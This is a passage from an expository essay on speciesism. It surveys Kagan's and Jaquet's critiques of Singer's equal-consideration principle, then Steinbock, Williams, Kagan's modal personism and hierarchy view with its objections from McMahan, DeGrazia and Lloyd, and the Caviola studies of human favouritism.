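In 1907 the philosopher Hastings Rashdall wrote that races with higher capacities had a right to more than equal consideration. Director doubts that any racist of the past really had peers who disagreed, but accepts the awkward consequence that a racist who did would not have been prejudiced. A more natural conclusion is that clever, well-read and sincere people can share a prejudice. In any case, Director says he is not defending speciesism itself, and people without prejudice can still give interests the wrong weight.

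### What are "like interests"?

Singer's principle is that we should give equal weight to like interests. Kagan points out that "like" can mean two things here. François Jaquet's article *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, which reuses Kagan's title, presents the objection as a dilemma and gives the fullest account of Singer's reply.

If "like" means equal in effect on well-being, Kagan has an apparent counterexample. Two people are equally miserable in jail for the same length of time, but one is innocent and the other committed a horrible crime. Kagan suggests that the innocent prisoner's pain should count for more. In Singer's weighted sum, the two pains would have the same $x$, but the guilty prisoner's $w$ would be less than 1. If Kagan is right, equal interests don't always deserve equal weight, and Singer can't reject speciesism just because it gives them unequal weight.

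Now suppose "like" means alike in every way that matters morally. Almost everyone would agree that interests alike in this sense deserve equal weight. But we can no longer use the principle to decide which features matter, and belonging to a human might be one of them. To apply it to people and pigs, Singer has to assume that species is irrelevant, which begs the question against the speciesist.

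According to Jaquet, Singer replied that he meant interests with an equal effect on well-being. He explained punishment by its deterrence of crime, adding that anyone who considers all interests equally must include those of future victims. Jaquet answers that this misses the point, because Kagan was suggesting that suffering matters less when someone deserves it, not asking whether we should punish the guilty. Nobody can combine that suggestion with giving equal interests equal weight.

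In a variation of the example, both prisoners have the same toothache and the prison doctor has one painkiller left. Nobody outside will ever learn who got it, so the choice can't deter anyone. If the doctor should give it to the innocent prisoner just because he is innocent, then desert affects how much weight each prisoner's interest has. A strict utilitarian will say that the doctor may as well toss a coin. That view isn't absurd, but many people will find it hard to accept.

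The painkiller case also helps answer an objection from Ross, who imagines we can release one of the two prisoners. He notes that we would release the innocent man even if that man found prison pleasant, so we must be responding to his unjust detention, not the weight of his suffering. This is a fair point about release, but in the painkiller case both men stay in prison.

Ross is also right that the importance of desert doesn't show that species matters. Singer could add an exception to his principle, so that equal interests count equally unless somebody deserves to suffer. Laboratory mice don't deserve to suffer, so the amended principle would protect them as well as the original did. But once Singer allows one exception, the speciesist can ask for another, and Singer needs a reason to refuse that doesn't assume that species is irrelevant.

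Jaquet finds two more apparent exceptions. Most people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone very unhappy than to someone already happy. This exception would hardly help the speciesist, since few humans are as badly off as a factory-farmed pig. Almost everyone also thinks parents should put their own children's interests ahead of the equal interests of strangers.

The exception for one's own children is a bigger problem for Singer. He could say that a girl's interests matter no more in themselves than anyone else's, and that only her parents must give them extra weight. But a speciesist could then say that human interests also matter no more in themselves, and that humans must give one another's interests extra weight because they belong to the same species. Jaquet notes that the weakened principle would be compatible with this view, which philosophers call indexical speciesism.

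### Does human equality support Singer's principle?

Singer derives his principle from human equality rather than simply asserting it. Jaquet objects that a rule covering only humans would explain that equality just as well, and would fit better with the common belief that only humans are equal. To extend this rule to pigs, Singer would have to add that discriminating by species is wrong, which is the conclusion he is arguing for.

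Jaquet also objects that speciesists reject equal consideration by definition, so Singer can't use it as a premise against them. Taken alone, this objection would make every valid argument question-begging, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject at least one of its premises. Singer's argument begs the question only if he gives speciesists no independent reason to accept the premise. The human-only rule is a problem because it lets them accept everything he says about human equality without extending equal consideration to animals.

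Singer could reply that a racist might do the same with a rule covering only white people, so the narrow rule can't be right just because it fits what people already believe. The reply is good, but it doesn't establish the wide rule either. Kagan's dilemma therefore succeeds against the argument as Singer stated it, although it gives no positive support to speciesism. Singer still needs to explain why skin colour is irrelevant and why the same explanation applies to species.

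### Is species like skin colour?

Jaquet proposes that skin colour and species are both merely biological. We have biological properties because we have bodies, and psychological properties, such as rationality and sentience, because we have minds. Some biological properties, perhaps including a complex nervous system, bring psychological ones with them. A *merely* biological property, such as eye colour, entails nothing about the mind. Jaquet's replacement for Singer's argument goes roughly like this:

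1. If two beings differ only in merely biological ways, their equal interests deserve equal weight.
2. The only property that separates all humans from all non-humans is being human, and it is merely biological.
3. So the equal interests of humans and non-humans deserve equal weight.

Jaquet supports the first premise with an example from the American philosopher James Rachels. In Eando Binder's story *The Teacher from Mars*, pupils on Earth torment a Martian teacher. The Martian is as intelligent and sensitive as any human and cares about the same things, but has a different kind of body. Rachels thought it obvious that this difference does not justify treating him with less respect.

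This is a better test than skin colour because the Martian belongs to another species. It would not persuade everyone, since the people in Caviola's studies who favoured a human over a more intelligent chimpanzee might agree with the pupils.

The new premise avoids the exceptions to Singer's principle. Guilt depends on what someone intended and did, and unhappiness is a state of mind, so neither is merely biological. Parenthood seems harder because it looks like a biological relation. Jaquet asks you to imagine that you have two children, one adopted and one biological. It would be wrong to give more weight to the biological child's interests merely because of the biological link. He thinks parenthood matters because parents take responsibility for their children and form bonds with them. A man who discovers that he fathered a child years ago may feel that he owes the child something, but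 he can explain this by his part in bringing the child into existence rather than by their shared genes.

Age is another possible exception, because we don't let small children vote or drive. Jaquet replies that these rules concern how we treat children and not how much their interests count. He also argues that the relevant age is that of the mind, not the body. If surgeons could move a twenty-year-old's mind into a ten-year-old's body, the resulting person should be able to vote.

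A reviewer gave Jaquet a harder case, in which two people aged 25 and 90 need the only available heart. Most of us would give it to the younger one. Jaquet answers that their interests are unequal, because the younger patient has more years to gain. He also says that his principle does not apply to people who differ psychologically, as these patients do, since one mind is much older than the other.

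That second answer undermines his own argument. An ordinary adult human and a pig differ psychologically far more than the two patients do, so the principle can't apply to them either. It covers only pairs with matching minds, such as the Martian and one of us, or a pig and a human with very severe brain damage. Jaquet's conclusion therefore doesn't follow, because his first premise is about individuals. Being human may be the only property that separates *all* humans from *all* other animals, but that is a fact about two groups.

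The argument can still work with a different first premise: nobody should give some interests extra weight *because of* a merely biological difference, whatever other differences there are. Speciesists do that, so they would be wrong even when comparing an ordinary human with a pig. But this version does not show that the human's and the pig's interests deserve equal weight. Someone who gives human interests more weight because humans can reason is relying on a psychological difference, and could accept the new premise without changing their mind about pigs.

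Jaquet argues that he is not begging the question, because some of his opponents accept his premise about biology. They say that being human is a social property rather than a merely biological one. He replies that some humans live cut off from any human community, so belonging to the species is not the same as belonging to the community. A speciesist can still insist that species is the one merely biological property that matters, but she can no longer support this by pointing to guilt or parenthood, and she has to explain why species is unlike skin colour, sex and eye colour.

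Jaquet still thinks that Singer's principle may be true. He is inclined towards utilitarianism, and he suspects that evolution gave us our intuitions about guilt and about our own children, whether or not they are correct. He thinks people favour the worse off because they confuse well-being with money. An extra pound does less good to a millionaire than to a beggar, but an extra unit of well-being is by definition worth the same to both. If he is right, the counterexamples fail and Singer's argument may be sound. It would still be a poor argument to use on a speciesist, who has no reason to accept its main premise unless something like utilitarianism already appeals to her.

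## Could humans count for more for some reason other than species?

Jaquet's argument is compatible with the view that humans count for more because of their mental capacities. The American philosopher Bonnie Steinbock defended that view three years after *Animal Liberation* appeared.

### Special capacities

Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, agrees with Singer that an animal's suffering always counts for something, and that talk of "intrinsic dignity" is no substitute for an argument. But she thinks that certain capacities entitle humans to a privileged position. Humans are responsible for what they do. If rats invade a house and bite the children, she points out, we can't persuade them that they are being unjust, so we can only try to get rid of them. Humans can also help someone simply because they recognise that pain is bad, whoever feels it. And they want to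 direct their own lives, so slavery is an affront to a human even if the master is kind, but it can't be an affront to a cow.

Singer argued that intelligence can't give humans greater moral weight, because nobody would accept a society that ranked people by it. Steinbock replies that a capacity can matter as a minimum requirement. Someone who passes a driving test with a perfect score, for example, has no more right to drive than someone who barely passes.

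Steinbock still has to explain why these capacities make human pain count for more. She answers that people in pain can't use them properly, so anyone who values human life more must also give human suffering more weight. But if a toothache keeps a surgeon from operating, the surgeon loses more than a dog with the same toothache, and Singer already counts that loss when he compares their interests. Steinbock gives no reason to add extra weight afterwards. The example of the rats doesn't provide one either, because we can't reason with a toddler who bites, and the toddler's pain still matters as much as anyone's.

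Steinbock admits that she has no "concrete and morally relevant difference" to justify experimenting on a chimpanzee rather than on a human with less capacity for reasoning. She argues instead that humans with severe impairments can't survive without our care, whereas most animals manage well on their own. She adds that we think "That could be me", because each of us might have been born with such an impairment but could not have been born a monkey. She concedes that her horror at experiments on these people may not be a moral emotion, but she sees nothing wrong in giving special care to our own species.

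Dependence doesn't distinguish the human from other animals, since a caged laboratory mouse also depends on people for every meal. Sparing the human by hurting the chimpanzee goes beyond special care, because it harms the chimpanzee for the human's benefit. The thought "That could be me" is more promising, and Kagan built a theory on a very similar idea almost forty years later.

### Loyalty to humanity

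The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought it a mistake to look for special capacities at all. When we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, he writes in *The Human Prejudice*, we send help without asking about their mental powers. "It's a human being" is already a reason. Williams means that humans matter more *to us*, not to the universe, since he thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything matters. He also challenges Singer to explain why self-awareness should be relevant to killing if being human is not, since we value both.

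Williams denies that this preference resembles racism. Like Kagan, he notes that racists relied on false claims about their victims, and he thinks the preference for humans doesn't need such claims. He adds that a white man who asks only how "we" should treat "them" ignores people who could answer him, whereas animals can't join the discussion.

Neither contrast helps much. The "pure racist" is as much of a problem for the first as he was for Kagan's test. The problem for the second is that babies can't join the discussion either.

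Williams argues mainly through a story about benevolent, fair-minded aliens who have learned that peaceful societies can't tolerate much attachment to one's own species or culture. They propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams says the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea we already use whenever we give humans special consideration. In a harsher version, the aliens might conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

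Most of us would side with the humans, but we could do so without giving human interests extra weight, by holding that nobody may wipe out innocent beings to increase total welfare. If humans planned to do the same to harmless Martians, many of us would side with the Martians. So the story is more of a problem for utilitarians, who judge acts by total welfare, than for the principle that equal interests get equal weight.

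Loyalty also has limits. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons and not for the neighbours' children's, but he may not experiment on those children to cure her. Loyalty to humanity might likewise justify rescuing a human before a dog, but it does much less to justify confining pigs. Williams accepts part of this, noting that violence and lies often accompany group loyalty and that critics of speciesism "quite often have a point about particular policies toward other animals".

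The American philosopher Cora Diamond made the related claim that "human being" is more than a biological term, and also means someone we name and eventually give a funeral. This describes well how people think, but community membership doesn't apply to all humans, or only to humans. Some humans live cut off from any community, as Jaquet pointed out, and many family dogs are named and buried.

### From Superman to modal personism

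Kagan thinks most people are not loyal to their species. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, Jaquet (2025) quotes Kagan's best-known example, in which Lex Luthor is killing Superman with Kryptonite. Superman is in great pain, and Kagan doubts that anyone except Luthor thinks this pain matters less because Superman isn't human. He says the same about the dying alien in the film *ET*. He concludes that people care about whether someone is a person, meaning a being that is self-conscious and at least minimally rational, whatever its species. Personism is the view that the interests of persons count for more than the equal interests of other beings.

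Superman is a poor test of whether people value humans for some reason other than species, because he looks exactly like a human. ET is a better test, but film audiences also cry over cartoon deer, so their sympathy for ET may not show that they think he counts as much as a human.

The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp heard Kagan's lecture and responded in the Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*. He accepts that persons may deserve a kind of respect that dogs don't, since it isn't really possible to be rude to a dog. But a quality that matters in one area of morality need not matter in others. The right to vote requires some rationality, for example, while the right not to be tortured requires only sentience. Crisp thinks that only the unpleasantness of suffering matters, which would make personism about suffering as unreasonable as racism. Kagan, like Steinbock, needs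 to explain why a rational being's pain should count for more.

Personism also leaves out humans who are not persons. To cover many of them, Kagan introduces the modal person, a being that is not a person but could have been one. Someone who suffered severe brain damage in the womb could have been a person without that damage, whereas a pig could never have been one. Modal personism gives both persons and modal persons a higher moral status than other beings. Kagan is not confident that anyone can defend this view adequately, but thinks it deserves further consideration.

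### Who could have been a person?

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan calls Kagan's arguments the best defence so far of the moral significance of belonging to the human species. But in *On 'Modal Personism'* he doubts that the view covers the people Kagan wants it to cover. McMahan believes that each of us is essentially a mind, something with the capacity for consciousness. An infant born without a cerebrum never has that capacity, so on this account there is a living human body but nobody who could have been a person. McMahan thinks most people with severe impairments lost the physical basis for personhood before they became conscious, so they could not have been persons either.

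McMahan admits that this account of identity is controversial. Kagan could say that each of us is a human organism, and that the same organism could have grown a normal brain. McMahan replies that if surgeons moved your cerebrum into another body, you would presumably go with it and leave your old organism behind.

McMahan's next objection doesn't depend on any theory of identity. Kagan's official definition of a modal person covers only beings that can no longer become persons. A healthy newborn still can, so it is neither a person nor a modal person, and an infant without a cerebrum would have a higher status than a healthy one. McMahan finds this impossible to believe. Kagan says he could widen the definition to include potential persons, and suggests that status might depend on how close a being is, or was, to being a person. But a late foetus is closer to being a person than an adult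 with a severe and permanent impairment. A late abortion might then be worse than killing such an adult to escape the burden of caring for them. Most people would reject that comparison, though some opponents of abortion may accept it.

A wider definition could also include dogs. McMahan imagines inserting genes into a dog so that its brain slowly grows new tissue and it becomes a person after several years. The dog would survive the change, just as a baby survives growing up. Once this was possible, ordinary dogs would be potential persons too. One could object that a baby's potential comes from within and the dog's from a laboratory, but McMahan thinks this is only a difference of degree.

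DeGrazia asks why it should matter what somebody could have been. Kagan had noted that it makes sense to regret missing something good more when we came close to getting it. DeGrazia agrees that losing a football match hurts more when the final kick bounces off the post than when it goes well wide, but the team gets no points either way. Although football's rules are conventions and moral status presumably is not, the example shows that regretting a loss is different from treating someone as if it had not happened.

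DeGrazia also compares two infants without cerebral hemispheres, one because of an accident of development in the womb and the other because of a genetic condition. If nobody could have existed with different genes, only the first infant could have been a person, so only the first gets the higher status, which DeGrazia finds implausible.

Neither infant can feel anything, so it is hard to say what the difference in status would amount to. Jaquet avoids this problem with a similar pair, Grace and Jane, who have interests but are neither rational nor self-aware. Kagan reports feeling that the interests of the one with the genetic condition matter much less. None of the people Jaquet asked agreed with Kagan.

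Singer replied that natural law ethicists have long defended a view similar to Kagan's, and that a large critical literature on it already exists. Natural law ethics bases morality on the natures of things, and its defenders often argue that every human has a rational nature, including those who never reason. Their view therefore includes every human, whereas Kagan's depends on what an individual could have been, so it may exclude some humans with genetic conditions. A long history of criticism also does not show that a view is false. But the comparison is useful because defenders of both views have to explain why a capacity that someone will never have should affect how much their pain matters now.

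### Multiplying well-being by status

Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) develops the idea into a wider theory, which he calls hierarchy. Its main rival is unitarianism, the view, held by Singer among others, that every being that counts morally has the same status. In Kagan's theory, a being's status depends mainly on its actual capacities, but what it could become, or could have been, can raise that status.

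To find out how much a benefit matters, one can multiply the gain in well-being by the status of whoever gets it. In Singer's weighted sum, each $w_i$ would become the moral status of the being whose interest it is:

$$\text{value of a benefit} = \text{status} \times \text{gain in well-being}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has a moral status of 1 and a dog 0.3, and that relieving a toothache is worth 10 units of well-being to each. Multiplying well-being by status gives a value of 10 for relieving the person's toothache and 3 for relieving the dog's. Relieving the person's toothache therefore takes priority over relieving three dogs' toothaches, which has a total value of 9, but not over relieving four dogs', which has a total value of 12. Relieving one dog's toothache also takes priority over relieving a person's headache if that is worth only 2 units to the person. A human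 with the mental capacities of a dog, who could have been a person, might have a status of 0.7, so relieving that human's toothache would have a value of 7.

That human still counts for less than other people. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan admits that most of us will find this hard to accept, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. Ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, so Isaac Newton might have had a slightly higher status than his neighbours. Kagan considers these differences trivial compared with the gap between a person and a fly. He also suggests that status might rise in steps, with all ordinary adults on the same step. This resembles Steinbock's pass mark, but with several marks instead of one. Small differences in capacity would then matter a great deal at the edge of a step.

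One of Kagan's main arguments for hierarchy starts from the common belief that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. Mice presumably have far less well-being than almost any human, so if mice and humans had the same moral status, we should often help the mice first. Kagan finds this absurd. A unitarian can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the belief that benefits to the worse off matter more, as Jaquet is inclined to do. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?*, instead reject Kagan's claim that unitarianism is too demanding.

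### Is it just bad luck?

Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, argues that every theory that ranks humans above animals faces a dilemma. If moral status depends on the capacities a being actually has, some humans with severe impairments rank with dogs or cows. If it depends on something else, such as what the being could have been, it is hard to see why that should matter so much.

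The best answer Lloyd can find for Kagan is that bad luck shouldn't deprive anyone of moral status. But then "bad luck" has to mean narrowly missing something, since otherwise a cow is as unlucky as a human with a severe impairment. Lloyd compares two poor children, one whose parents lost the family fortune on the stock market just before the birth and one whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but nobody thinks this child deserves more help. Lloyd adds that near misses seem worse mostly because of how they feel. If Bill Gates hands out $100 bills at your office while you are out buying coffee, you will be annoyed, but you are no poorer than if he had never come.

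The defence from luck also applies only to bad luck. If a genetic fluke gave a dog a human mind, Kagan would give the dog a high status and subtract nothing for its good luck. That is surely right, but it means luck can change a being's status drastically, and Kagan needs to explain why only good luck does so.

The example of the children weakens the appeal to luck, but modal personism might have some other basis. Roberts (2018), in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that Kagan can support the view with anything more than intuition.

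Lloyd questions the intuitions too. He agrees with Kagan that a human's toothache matters more than a mouse's equally painful one, but thinks this is because the toothache spoils the human's work and conversation. To remove that difference, he imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe. The human was doing nothing in particular, and the pains are equal, brief and immediately forgotten. Lloyd finds that neither matters more. Kagan at first told Lloyd that he shared this reaction, but later felt inclined to think that the human's pain counts for more, though he felt this less strongly than in the toothache case.

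### Are most people speciesists?

Kagan's claim that most people are modal personists, not speciesists, is partly psychological, and Jaquet thinks it is false. He first objects to Kagan's definition of a speciesist as someone who thinks human interests count for more than those of *all* non-humans. Jaquet imagines Barb, a white woman who is rude to black people but considers Asians and Latinos her equals. Barb is obviously a racist, and similarly, someone who treats Superman as an equal can still be a speciesist about pigs.

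That is a good objection to the definition, but it doesn't show why people discount pigs' interests. Kagan can say they do so because pigs are not persons. To decide between the two explanations, we need cases in which a person belongs to another species.

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 participants. In one study, as Jaquet describes it, participants imagined the Atlans, an alien species with mental abilities like ours. A human and an Atlan were about to die, and participants could save only one. If they cared only about personhood, they should have tossed a coin. Only a third said they would, while more than half said they would save the human. When the alternative was a newly discovered ape with similar mental abilities, 85 percent chose the human.

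Species can't be the whole explanation, because the Atlan and the ape are equally non-human and the ape did much worse. Perhaps participants found it harder to believe in an ape with a human-like mind. But personhood can't be the whole explanation either, and the result for the Atlans counts against Kagan's view. In an earlier paper, *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) similarly found that people value members of some species less even after the researchers account for beliefs about intelligence and sentience.

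Kagan could reply that people use species as a rough sign of personhood, since it is much easier to see that someone is human than to test their mind. Jaquet answers by imagining glasses that make persons glow, which would identify them more reliably than species does. If people cared only about personhood, they would put on the glasses and start treating humans who didn't glow as they now treat animals, but hardly anyone would do that. This argument counts against ordinary personism, but a modal personist would also protect many of the humans who didn't glow. For the same reason, Kagan can accept another finding of the 2022 studies, that participants thought mental capacity mattered more for animals than for humans.

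The Atlans remain a problem for Kagan because they are actual persons. He might say that people save the human out of loyalty, without thinking that human lives are worth more. Caviola and colleagues found some support for this. Many of their participants thought *every* individual should put its own species first, so an Atlan should presumably save the Atlan. This view is called indexical speciesism. Some participants also thought that humans have more value in themselves. But a person who saves the human out of loyalty still gives one interest more weight than an equal one because of species, so Kagan's claim that most people are not speciesists is probably wrong.
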